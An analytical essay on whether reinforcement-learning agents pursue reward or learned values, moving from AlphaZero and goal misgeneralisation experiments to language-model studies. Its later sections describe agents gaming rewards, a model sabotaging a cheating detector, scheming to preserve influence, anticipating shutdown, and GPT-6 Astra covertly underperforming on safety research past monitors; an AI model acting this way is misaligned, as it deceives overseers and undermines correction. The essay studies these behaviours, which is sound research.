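Another objection relies on theorems showing that certain learning methods end up with the policy that maximises reward. Turner points out that these theorems assume the agent keeps trying every action in every state. A person learning this way would have to try every drug, and a robot would soon destroy itself.

This reply is weaker for chess than for the real world. A lost game does AlphaZero no harm, because it starts another from the same position, and the noise added at the root of its search makes it try moves it would otherwise neglect. Chess comes about as close to meeting the theorems' assumptions as any interesting task can. But self-play failed to find the ring attacks in Go, so even in board games the learned values can stay wrong for a very long time.

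In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a post from March 2024, Turner called reward "a tool used to control the strength of parameter updates". He was criticising a passage in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that says reinforcement learning typically creates a system that seeks to maximise a reward signal. According to Turner, no one had ever trained an artificial system that intentionally did so.

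Turner's description of reward fits policy gradient methods much better than it fits AlphaZero. In REINFORCE, the result z multiplies the size of a weight change, which is the role he describes. In AlphaZero, v learns to predict z, and the search then ranks moves by v. Even if z were called a "label", AlphaZero would still play the moves whose predicted label is highest. The trained rubbish robot may contain no estimate of its reward, but AlphaZero contains one, and its search looks for moves that make that estimate large.

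Turner accepts that planning can aim at reward. His examples are an exhaustive calculation backwards from the end of a game and AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that picks the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable models of its environment. He puts AlphaZero in a different class because he thinks most of its strength comes from its learned evaluator, which makes the program very strong even without search. He would call AlphaZero a reward optimiser if most of its strength came from searching on the true reward. The evaluator may have learned to value things that went with winning in past games, such as capturing pieces or something stranger.

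### Branwen's reply

The writer Gwern Branwen disputed this in an exchange with Turner under the 2024 post. He had complained that Turner treats planning as an awkward exception to be dealt with in a footnote, when any highly capable agent would plan.

According to Branwen, the search is the real algorithm and the network only makes it faster. He compares the network to a *cache*, a store of earlier results that saves a program from computing them again. Adding a cache doesn't change which function a program computes. Given enough simulations, the search converges on the true value of every move, whatever the network's initial estimates. If the network overrates a capture, deeper search finds that the capture loses and stops choosing it. A wrong estimate is therefore a sign of ignorance rather than of a different goal.

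He adds that the training method makes no difference. Even if someone evolved AlphaZero's network by keeping the better of many random variants, instead of fitting v to game results, the finished program would still plan through a simulator of the game and score finished games by who won.

His best-known evidence is that Go programs play safe when ahead and gamble when behind. A program that had learned to maximize territory would do neither. AlphaZero's habit of stalemating its opponent in the chess variant where stalemate wins seems to be evidence of the same kind.

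All of this is good evidence that AlphaZero's goal isn't capturing pieces or surrounding points. It is much weaker evidence that the planning aims at reward, since a search guided only by v would behave the same way. The network learned v from wins and losses, so v already ignores the size of a win. The AlphaZero that played for stalemates had trained from scratch on the changed rules, so its network and its scoring code agreed. When they agree, we can't tell from a match which of them was responsible for the play.

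The comparison with a cache is also flawed, because an ordinary cache holds results that the full computation once produced, and nobody has ever run the full computation for chess. Instead, v stores something like the average result of games between imperfect players, which for some positions is the opposite of the true value. Branwen also uses the word "amortisation", which here means doing a large calculation in advance, during training. That is closer, though the calculation done in training was a different and much smaller one.

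Real programs run a limited number of simulations, so the convergence of search with unlimited simulations does not describe them. Even with ten million simulations per move, KataGo lost 72% of its games to the ring attack.

### Planning by learned value

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way brains do, frames the question differently from both. He asks what an agent uses to judge whether a future it imagines is good. It could use the *reward function*, which is the code that returns the actual reward, or the *value function*, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come.

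Reward and value can differ a great deal even when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose an agent's reward at each moment is its height above the ground. At the top of a slide its reward is high, but the value of being there is low because it is about to slide to the bottom. In chess the two can differ throughout the game, since the reward is 0 until the last move.

Byrnes applied this to AlphaZero in a forum comment. The program explores possible continuations and evaluates them with the learned value function v, except in the rare cases where the game is about to end. Its planning therefore aims at a high learned value. Reward acts from outside, during training, by correcting v after each game. On this view, v is like a person's preferences, and reward is more like something that revises those preferences from time to time.

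Byrnes calls the agreement between these two functions *inner alignment* in *The technical alignment problem*, part of a series he last revised in January 2026. An agent is inner-aligned when its value function rates each plan by the reward the plan would actually bring. He stresses that this does not happen automatically. *Outer alignment*, the other half of the problem, means that the reward function matches what the designer wanted. This half is easy in chess, because the designers wanted a program that wins and the score depends only on what happens on the board.

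If v were right for every position, choosing by v and choosing by reward would always give the same move, and the dispute would make no practical difference. The moves can differ only where v is wrong. How often that happens depends on the task, which is why Byrnes doubts that we can rely on the value function to approach the reward function in general. Outside games, the environment changes, many actions cannot be undone, and there are far too many possible actions to try them all.

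He also gives a reason to expect more capable agents to plan as AlphaZero does. Suppose an agent has a vague idea for a new kind of microscope. Nobody could write a reward function that scores such a vague idea, but a learned value function can rate it, just as v rates a middlegame position. Planning therefore has to rely more on learned values as tasks become more open-ended.

### Reversing the score

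We can only tell the views apart when reward and learned value disagree. The following example illustrates such a case, but no one has run it as an experiment.

Suppose AlphaZero's network is fixed after training, and someone then changes the simulator's scoring so that a checkmated player receives +1 and the opponent −1. The search uses the new scores whenever a simulation reaches the end of a game. The network still rates positions as it learned to, for example giving −0.8 to a position that would be badly lost in ordinary chess.

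White has a move that leads by force to White being checkmated. (Black would rather not give checkmate under the new scoring, so White has to leave Black no alternative. Chess composers call this kind of problem a selfmate.) Let s be the share of the evaluations below this move that come from finished games. The move's average is then

Q = s × (+1) + (1 − s) × (−0.8) = 1.8s − 0.8

If finished games supply 5% of the evaluations, Q is 0.05 − 0.76 = −0.71, and the program avoids the move even though it leads to the highest reward in the game. At 60%, Q is 0.60 − 0.32 = +0.28, and the program favors the move. If s is the share of evaluations that come from finished games, Q changes sign when 1.8s = 0.8, at about 44%. A move that wins by force has a Q of the same size and opposite sign, so the program's preference between the two moves switches at the same share.

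At 5%, Turner would say that the program has failed the test for a reward optimiser, because it chose its task, winning at chess, over the reward. Byrnes would agree that the planning followed the learned value, but would add that another round of training would rewrite that value. Branwen would say that the learned value was an out-of-date cache of a function that someone had changed. Either a longer search or more training would fix this, making the program as good at losing as it had been at winning.

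When 60% of simulations reach the end of the game, Turner's criterion counts the program as searching on reward. All three would predict the same move. With a low enough share of finished games, the criterion would not count the program as searching on reward, even though the algorithm and weights are the same. The share is close to zero in the opening and can be large in a simple endgame, so the answer to whether AlphaZero's planning aims at reward can change during a single game.

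Psychologists use a similar test on animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. If the rat stops pressing at once, it was acting for the sake of the food, and if it carries on, it was acting out of habit. By this standard, AlphaZero plays the last few moves of a game for the sake of reward and plays the opening out of habit.

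### Why a longer search is slow to help

The calculation with fixed shares is a simplification, because a real search uses v to choose where to look. Suppose the selfmate move has a prior of 30%, which is generous for a move that loses, and a rival move keeps an average of +0.8. In a search of 800 simulations with c = 1.5, the selfmate move's exploration bonus is about 12.7/(1 + n) after n visits, so its total score falls below the rival's after about seven visits. Each simulation adds at most one new position, so these few visits can't reach a checkmate ten turns away. The selfmate move's average therefore stays at −0.8, unaffected by the change in scoring.

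The main weakness in Branwen's argument from convergence is that the error steers the search away from the evidence that would expose it. He is right that the search would correct the error eventually, since the exploration bonus keeps growing.

In the queen endgame from the first section, queen to f8 is still checkmate under the reversed scoring, but it is now worth −1 to White, while the stalemate is still worth 0. The idle move, queen to e1, leads to a position that the network rates at −0.8 for Black, and so at +0.8 for White. The program therefore plays the idle move, keeps its winning position, and avoids checkmate on every later turn until the fifty-move rule ends the game. White could never have received a positive reward, because that would require Black to give checkmate, which a lone king cannot do. White ends up with the best available reward, 0, even though the search was aiming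 for positions that the network rated highly.

Some cases also fully support Branwen's view. One of his examples is a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first move. The best possible agent presses it and never learns anything about Othello. Suppose someone added such a button to chess after AlphaZero's training and gave it a prior of 5%. The search would try the button early, get a true +1, and spend nearly all its remaining simulations there. AlphaZero would press the button in its first game, with no training on it. It would get the reward without doing the task, and Turner's definition requires only that an agent reliably make such choices.

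It would not do so reliably, however. If the button became available only after twenty strange-looking moves, the search would almost certainly miss it.

### Programs that search on real results

The same reversal affects programs related to AlphaZero differently, depending on how much their search uses real results. The table assumes a position that the player to move loses in 90% of ordinary games and wins in the other 10%, so a well-trained network and a large number of playouts would both rate it at −0.8.

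| Program | What scores the positions in its search | Score of the losing line after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Older Monte Carlo programs | Results of quick playouts to the end of the game | +0.80 |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Playouts and the value network, with equal weight | 0 |
| AlphaZero, 60% finished games | True scores and the value network | +0.28 |
| AlphaZero, 5% finished games | True scores and the value network | −0.71 |
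| MuZero | The learned network alone | −0.80 |

If the scoring were reversed, the older programs would start playing to lose from the first move, because every number in their search is a real result under the current scoring. Go players first noticed safe play when ahead and gambling when behind in these programs, and in their case the behaviour does show a search on reward. MuZero's search, by contrast, never consults the rules about who has won, so it would not respond to the change however many simulations it ran. With its network fixed, a longer search converges on whatever the learned model contains. Branwen's argument from convergence therefore does not apply to MuZero, although it plays chess as well as AlphaZero.

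This family of programs became stronger as its search stopped using real game results. In small games, by contrast, the perfect solvers for Connect Four and Chomp search using only true results. These solvers are reward optimisers by any definition, including Turner's, but their method becomes infeasible for games far smaller than chess.

### What the Elo gap measures

Turner's test depends on how much of the program's strength comes from search. Search added 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero, which seems to weaken Turner's remark that the program is very good without search.

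But the gain from search doesn't settle whether AlphaZero meets Turner's criterion, because removing the search removes both the look-ahead and the true scores at the ends of games, and the criterion concerns only the scores. It is more informative to keep the look-ahead and remove the scores. MuZero comes close to that, and it plays at least as well as AlphaZero. The opposite comparison would keep the true scores and replace v with random numbers. A program like that can find a mate in one or two, but with 800 simulations it would play the opening more or less at random, as AlphaZero did when its training started.

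So Turner is right that true reward contributes little to AlphaZero's strength during play, but not for the reason he gives. Search matters a lot, and nearly all of its benefit comes from applying the learned value to later positions. MuZero isn't a perfect control, because its network differs from AlphaZero's in other ways, and overall match results could hide a weakness in endgames.

### An estimate or a preference

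Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to describe v. Branwen sees it as a belief about how much reward will follow, while Byrnes sees it as closer to a preference, because the agent accepts or rejects plans according to it. KataGo's ring of stones fits either description. One could say that KataGo plays for reward and falsely believes the ring is safe, or that it values having the ring, and that this value was useful until KataGo met an opponent who knew how to surround the ring.

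AlphaZero's code gives one reason to prefer the first description. Where the rules can score a position, the search uses that score and ignores v, so the program treats v as an estimate of the real score. However, DeepMind's programmers wrote this step into the search. Training did not produce it, the network plays no part in it, and MuZero does not have it.

The second description is better at predicting moves. In the middle of a game, v is a better guide than the scoring rule to what AlphaZero will do, and the reversal shows that this stays true when the two conflict. A person usually gives up a false belief when someone points out the facts, but during play a fact about the score can affect v only if a simulation gets to the end of the game. Training does let the score change v, so whether AlphaZero has reward as its goal depends largely on whether "AlphaZero" means the finished player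 or the player together with the process that trained it. Branwen tends to mean the player and its training, and Turner the finished player, so many of their statements do not contradict each other.

Their disagreement still matters in practice, because people copy, sell and use players that have finished training. Byrnes's account is the most accurate of the three for predicting how such a player will behave. The player plans toward a learned estimate of reward, and uses the actual reward instead only when its search reaches the end of the game.

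### Whether "goal" applies to a board-game program

Some writers on AI alignment doubt that any program trained by current reinforcement learning has values, or is an agent in more than a technical sense. They could reject the question of whether AlphaZero has reward as its goal. On their view, the goals belong to the researchers at DeepMind, who wanted a method that would play several games well and tried designs until they had one. AlphaZero itself is a function that takes in a position and returns a move, and saying that it has a goal is a figure of speech, like saying that water wants to run downhill.

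Several facts about AlphaZero support this. Its network has no input for reward and no memory of earlier games except what training left in the weights. It doesn't plan beyond the current game or do anything to ensure that there will be another. The policy and value outputs of such a network can also favor different moves in the same position, as Leela's did when its policy gave low probability to the winning sacrifices. This makes it hard to attribute a single goal to the system, at least until a search has combined the two outputs.

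Still, the comparison with water goes too far. Water takes the same path whatever lies at the end of it, whereas AlphaZero compares the results it predicts for different moves and looks for another way to win if the opponent blocks one. Someone who knows only that the program plays to win can predict that it will escape a threat to its king, even in a position new to both of them. This is most of what people mean by "goal", and it doesn't require feelings or a self. Reversing the scoring makes sense as a test only because there is some regularity of this kind to disturb.

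A more careful objection is that "goal-directedness" can mean several different things. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (x-risk is short for existential risk) calls the concept vague and warns that the kind produced by training or commercial pressure may not be the kind that would make a system dangerous. One precise version is utility maximisation, which means always doing what maximises some fixed measure of how good things are, given one's beliefs about the world. AI Impacts notes that, for many such measures, a utility maximiser would quickly gain an interest in controlling everything that gives it any influence over the result.

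AlphaZero satisfies the definition only roughly, because its selection rule is designed to try some moves that don't look best, and its visit counts lean towards the priors. Still, with the result of the game as the measure and v as the beliefs, the definition is a fair summary of how it plays. AlphaZero also shows a small version of the interest in control, since the trained network rates positions higher for mobility and threats to the enemy king, and much of strong chess consists of taking options away from the opponent.

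That interest doesn't extend beyond the board, but this has little to do with how strong the goal is. AlphaZero's moves change only the position, and its simulator represents nothing else. A chess move can't affect the code that decides who has won. The program therefore never faces the choice in Turner's definition between earning the score and getting it some other way, unless somebody adds a button that sets the score directly.

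A robot that plays on a real board in front of a human judge is in a different situation, because its arm can move a piece while the judge looks away, or knock over the clock. If its model of the world includes the judge, its search can reach futures in which the judge records a win that never happened. Whether it would pursue those futures depends on the value it has learned to assign to them, and neither chess nor self-play would have taught it to rate them correctly.

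## When learned goals depart from the reward

No chess move can tamper with the score, so AlphaZero had a protection that a robot able to knock over the chess clock would lack. AlphaZero's reward also matched what its designers wanted, a program that wins. Its training covered most of what it would meet later, because its matches were chess games like the ones it had practised on. Under these conditions, a program that pursued reward, one that pursued its learned value and one that tried to win would play almost identically, so AlphaZero's games provide little evidence about which of them it is.

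Each condition can fail on its own. Even in Go, KataGo's self-play training had a gap, and opponents beat it by building rings of stones that had rarely come up in that training. KataGo still seemed to be trying to win those games. In other tasks, a gap in training leaves an agent skilfully pursuing a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, while the rest of the layout varied. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over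 obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

The reward in this experiment was correct, but going to the coin and going right earned the same in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the rewarded goal.

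The agent still picks up many coins by accident, because they often lie in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the 59.13% could be mistaken for evidence that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin. The paper suggests that even the small difference between the agents may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

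Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value estimate, which its training method uses alongside the policy. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. They then made the end wall passable. The value peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin had always been, but the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So the agent had learned to assign high value to the wall, but its policy had learned to move right.

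In this kind of training, the value estimate helps train the policy but plays no part in choosing moves afterwards. AlphaZero's search uses both, so a value estimate can outweigh the policy's prior. Byrnes's account of planning by learned value therefore fits AlphaZero better than the CoinRun agent, whose value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The same researchers found other agents that pursued a substitute for the rewarded goal. A simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Because the rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, the training doesn't determine whether choosing the gem was a mistake.

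In a third maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. AlphaZero also came to value material, which is useful only for winning. But its games included many positions where extra material didn't help, whereas the maze agent had never had more keys than it needed during training.

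### Skilled agents with the wrong aim

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem by behaviour, without requiring a goal stored inside the network. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it could easily do the intended task in the new situation, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition also covers systems that never received a reward, such as the language model in the last row of this table.

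| Task | What training taught | What changed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples and monsters | Collect apples (+1) and avoid monsters (−1); shields destroy monsters | Games lasted 200 steps instead of 25, so the monsters ran out | Kept collecting shields at the expense of apples |
| Trees | Chop trees, which regrow faster when more are left | The agent became good at chopping | Cleared nearly all the trees |
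| Coloured spheres | Visit spheres in the right order, which a partner often demonstrates | The partner used a wrong order | Followed the partner |
| Arithmetic | Ask for the values of two unknowns, then answer | The sum had no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

The coloured spheres are the most informative case about reward. The agent lost points whenever it visited a wrong sphere, and its network received its past reward as an input, which AlphaZero's never does. It could have used this information to start exploring. Instead it followed the misleading partner and scored far worse than an agent moving at random, though nobody had designed it to fail. Training the agent on reward, and even giving it its past reward as an input, had not made it act on reward.

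The tree-chopping agent never stopped learning, so it could correct its mistake. At first, better chopping always brought more reward. Then the agent became good enough to strip the land, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that bare land never recovered, the agent drove the trees extinct, and further learning could not help.

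More varied training fixed some of these failures. An agent that practised the monster game for 100 steps at a time behaved almost exactly like one that practised for 200, because both had seen what happens after the last monster is gone. But a designer can only add variation they know is missing. Shah and colleagues note that they built many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how often goal misgeneralisation happens in practice.

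Their most realistic example is also their least certain. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting although its training was supposed to make it harmless. It may have learned to be informative whatever the question. But the people who rated its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so the reward itself may have favoured the advice. Outside simple test environments, it can be hard to tell whether the reward was wrong or the agent learned the wrong thing from it.

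### How rare a missing case can be

In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of making such levels rarer. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of training levels, and the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner then earns an average reward at most α below the best possible. If training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, and α is at most ε, it may produce the policy that always goes to the corner.

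Their experiments fit this argument. With ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of three mazes until about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the intended one. In the third maze, about 1% was enough.

The proposed remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns there. The corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a lot when it is elsewhere, so a program that picks high-regret levels keeps giving the mouse the levels it gets wrong. In theory, an agent that nearly minimises its worst regret cannot have this fault. In the experiments, the strongest version, which knew the best possible reward exactly and could edit levels, worked even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

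With a cruder estimate of the best possible reward, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the maze with keys and chests. If no training level distinguishes the goals, the method fails unless it can build one that does. The reward must also be correct in the rare levels that distinguish them. Go has an exact reward, yet KataGo was still vulnerable to new ring-shaped attacks after being repeatedly attacked and retrained. A guarantee that assumes a perfect search for weak points therefore gives little confidence about much larger tasks.

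### Preferences with a history

The experiments so far compare an agent's behaviour with one intended goal. Brown and Young (2026) asked whether the unintended preferences form a pattern in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, most on two different targets in turn. Then they offered each agent all 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

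If an agent's preferences are coherent, each object can have a score such that

probability of reaching A before B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Elo ratings use the same kind of formula. Under this formula, an agent that picks A over B 73% of the time, and B over C equally often, should pick A over C about 88% of the time. Scores that Brown and Young fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Training had not required this consistency, because the agents had only seen one object at a time.

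Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in the choice between the gem and the line, so which feature matters more depends on the details of the task and network. Preferences from the first stage of training often lasted through the second, even when the second target shared no feature with the first. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and hardly learned to value the new one. Reversing the order of the targets could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

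Training on reward removes an earlier goal only where pursuing that goal lowers the reward. AlphaGo Zero lost its early preference for capturing stones, probably because greedy capturing began to lose games. In the mazes, the agent's old preference did not lower its reward, because the old target was absent.

### When the reward itself is wrong

*Specification gaming* is the opposite failure, in which the agent earns a high reward through behaviour the designer didn't want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, a boat collected points by going round in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. A program that earns reward when its code passes some tests can replace the tests with ones that always pass. By contrast, an agent that has misgeneralised its goal, such as the one that ran past the coin, earns a low reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes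 that a single system can suffer from both failures, if its designers reward the wrong thing and it then learns to pursue something else.

Chess leaves little room for this, but most things people want from a machine have no such exact scoring rule.

### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human text is reaching its limits. They say agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, as AlphaZero did. They acknowledge that earlier agents of this kind never got from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague rewards.

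Many language models learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this limits how good the agent can become, since it can't discover a strategy that its judges fail to appreciate. They want *grounded* rewards, which measure what happened after someone acted. For example, an expert might score a cake recipe by reading it, whereas a grounded reward would come from someone who had eaten the cake. A health assistant could learn from its user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

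An agent trained on one fixed measurement would make a poor general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" suggests a reward function that adapts to the user. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number. If the user asked to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user would also report how satisfied they were, which would adjust how the network weighs these signals. The agent would learn a lot from the plentiful measurements, and a small amount of human feedback would keep the reward in line with what the user wants.

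The agent could also learn a model of the world and plan with it, for instance by predicting how a user's sleep would change if the user joined a gym. This resembles MuZero more than AlphaZero, because the model also has to predict the reward.

Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this in 2026 with agents meant to discover new knowledge for themselves, according to Sovereign AI (2026), one of its British public investors. The company raised $1.1 billion in April, Fortune (2026) reports. Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, whose agents are also meant to keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

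### Byrnes's objections

Byrnes replied in 2025 with a post, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the adaptive reward would not make it safe.

Byrnes starts with specification gaming. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, the agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If the reward is a Spanish exam result in five years' time, the agent could gather money for tutors or bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into reporting satisfaction. He thinks an adaptive reward function does not help if every reward function it can choose from is dangerous when an agent pursues it hard enough.

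Byrnes's next objection builds on his account of planning by learned value. Training keeps the value estimate close to the true reward in familiar situations, but an inventive agent is valuable because it comes up with unfamiliar plans, where the two can diverge. He gives the example of a person who refuses an addictive drug because of their learned values, even though the drug would produce a strong reward in the brain. Some people with alcoholism even take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, in effect editing their own reward function to match their values. A programmer who had written that reward function would have lost control of what the agent does.

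In AlphaZero, planning further ahead tends to expose such errors, but with a learned reward it can make their effects worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a biased reward model can plan more competently towards the wrong goal as its model of the world improves.

Byrnes's last objection is that correction may come too late. Once an agent has carried out a bad plan, the reward function can lower the value of similar plans. This works well in chess, where each game starts from a fresh board, but not if the plan was to copy the agent to another computer or rewrite its reward function. Developers today notice bad behaviour, switch the agent off, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can foresee being switched off and plan around it, perhaps by hiding what it is doing.

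The tree-chopping agent is a small precedent for this last argument, since learning corrected its behaviour only when the trees could grow back. The other two objections predict different behaviour. An agent that puts the tracker on a paint shaker is planning accurately for the reward its designers wrote, while an agent whose learned values reject unfamiliar plans might never consider doing so. Byrnes thinks these two distortions are unlikely to cancel out. But his most confident prediction, that such an agent would almost certainly be callous towards people and merely act kind, goes well beyond the experiments, which show agents learning hard-to-predict substitutes for the intended goal, such as reaching a corner or following a partner.

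### Replies

Silver had addressed part of this in a podcast, using the example of a machine that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. If the system's overall goal were human well-being, he said, and it could read people's signals of distress, it would change course as soon as the paperclips began to upset them. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that much research remained. Byrnes objects that an agent rewarded for fewer distress signals can suppress the signals. Silver's answer also depends on people becoming distressed while the agent can still be stopped.

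In a talk, Sutton asked whether the threat comes from future AI systems themselves or is something people project onto them, since the systems don't exist yet. Byrnes answers that Sutton's own paper predicts a good deal about such systems from how their algorithms work, and that we can reason about their motives in the same way.

A commenter under Byrnes's post made the more promising argument that AlphaZero became so strong partly because games are easy to make cheat-proof. In real tasks, an agent that games its reward writes papers that look good but are wrong, or code that passes the tests but doesn't otherwise work. Such specification gaming would make the agent less capable as well as less safe, so companies would have to solve much of the problem before they could build anything dangerous.

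Byrnes thinks a company that only wants useful work could easily get around this. Its staff could press a reward button only when they were sure a project had succeeded, for example once the money was in the bank. An agent able to learn from such rare rewards would do real work for them until it could seize the button. He does not think the method would help with AI safety research, where people can press the button for an argument that is convincing but wrong.

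I think Byrnes has the stronger argument when a result is easy to check, but the commenter's point is persuasive for long projects whose faults emerge slowly. Neither has measured how much useful work is of each kind.

### Why language models are a different case

Most of the agents above started with random weights. The rubbish-collecting robot in Turner's example had no concept of a reward button when its trainer first pressed it, so the press couldn't strengthen thoughts about the button. Language models are trained on text about tests, graders and reward before reinforcement learning begins, which is why Turner made his 2025 concession. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present early in reinforcement learning, and if they occur on the way to a high score, training can strengthen them too.

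Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, provide a simple mathematical picture of this. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies:

probability of an answer = the sum, over all policies i, of wᵢ × (the probability that policy i gives that answer)

Each weight wᵢ comes from a raw score ηᵢ, as a move's prior does in AlphaZero's network. If reinforcement learning changes only these scores, a policy's score rises at the rate

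wᵢ × (average reward of policy i − average reward of the whole mixture)

In the long run, all the weight goes to the policies with the highest reward in training, whatever they do elsewhere. The factor wᵢ also means that a policy with almost no weight at the start grows very slowly. Suppose doing a task as asked earns 0.70 on average, and doing whatever satisfies the grader earns 0.75. If the second policy starts with a weight of 10%, it gains on the first about 90 times as fast as it would from a weight of 0.1%. Turner's argument about agents that start from scratch corresponds to a starting weight near zero, which pretraining can raise.

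Barzdukas and colleagues then built such mixtures out of small language models. They taught the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to answer school science questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when the same question was labeled B, and Bob did the reverse. After the researchers rewarded correct answers only on questions labeled A, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on those questions and fell from 40% to zero on questions labeled B.

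In another experiment, researchers labeled tasks by year. Rewarding the model on tasks marked 2025 improved it on those tasks, but it still underperformed on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not improve it on 2027 tasks. The continual learning that Silver and Sutton propose might not fix such a flaw, because the model could keep improving on the current year's tasks while still underperforming on later ones. The researchers built in the flaw deliberately and say that natural failures may look different. Their result shows that a model can score well in training despite such a flaw, but not how often such flaws arise.

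### What reinforcement learning has done to their motives

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to behave badly in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

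A desire for reward doesn't easily explain why the model sabotaged a detector, because doing so earned it nothing in training. Another result also counts against that explanation. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other misconduct disappeared. Training rewarded the same actions in both cases, so the difference lay in what the actions meant. Without that permission, the model seems to have learned from its training that it was the kind of system that breaks rules, and then behaved like one. Anthropic chose tasks that it knew were easy to cheat on and supplied the model with ways to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

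In *The Behavioral Selection Model for Predicting AI Motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argue that a motive gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to keep it. Several very different motives do well by this standard. A model could seek reward for its own sake. It could have an unrelated long-term aim and behave well in training to preserve its influence. Or it could have a patchwork of narrower drives, like the CoinRun agent's drive to go right, that together score highly.

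All of these can produce the same behaviour in training, so we can't tell them apart by scores alone. Which one a model ends up with depends on what it was like before reinforcement learning and on which motives are easiest to reach. In the mixture formula, they would be policies with equal rewards, and the one with the largest starting weight would pull ahead. We can't use this argument to predict the outcome without an estimate of those weights, and nobody has a good one.

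On November 4, 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI reported a case that does not fit any of these motives neatly. On matched coding tasks, its model GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16% when it framed the work as research on making AI more capable. The model did not mention that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. OpenAI found essentially no gap in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-6 Astra, the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

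A model that cared only about its grade would have no obvious reason to do worse because of a task's subject, so this is evidence against the simplest picture of a reward-seeker. OpenAI reported that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, which may mean that the model was acting on something like a principle. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. Alternatively, reward on one set of tasks may have strengthened a disposition that leads to different behavior on others, a mechanism that Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated. Both explanations could be true, and the growth of the gap during training does not distinguish between them.
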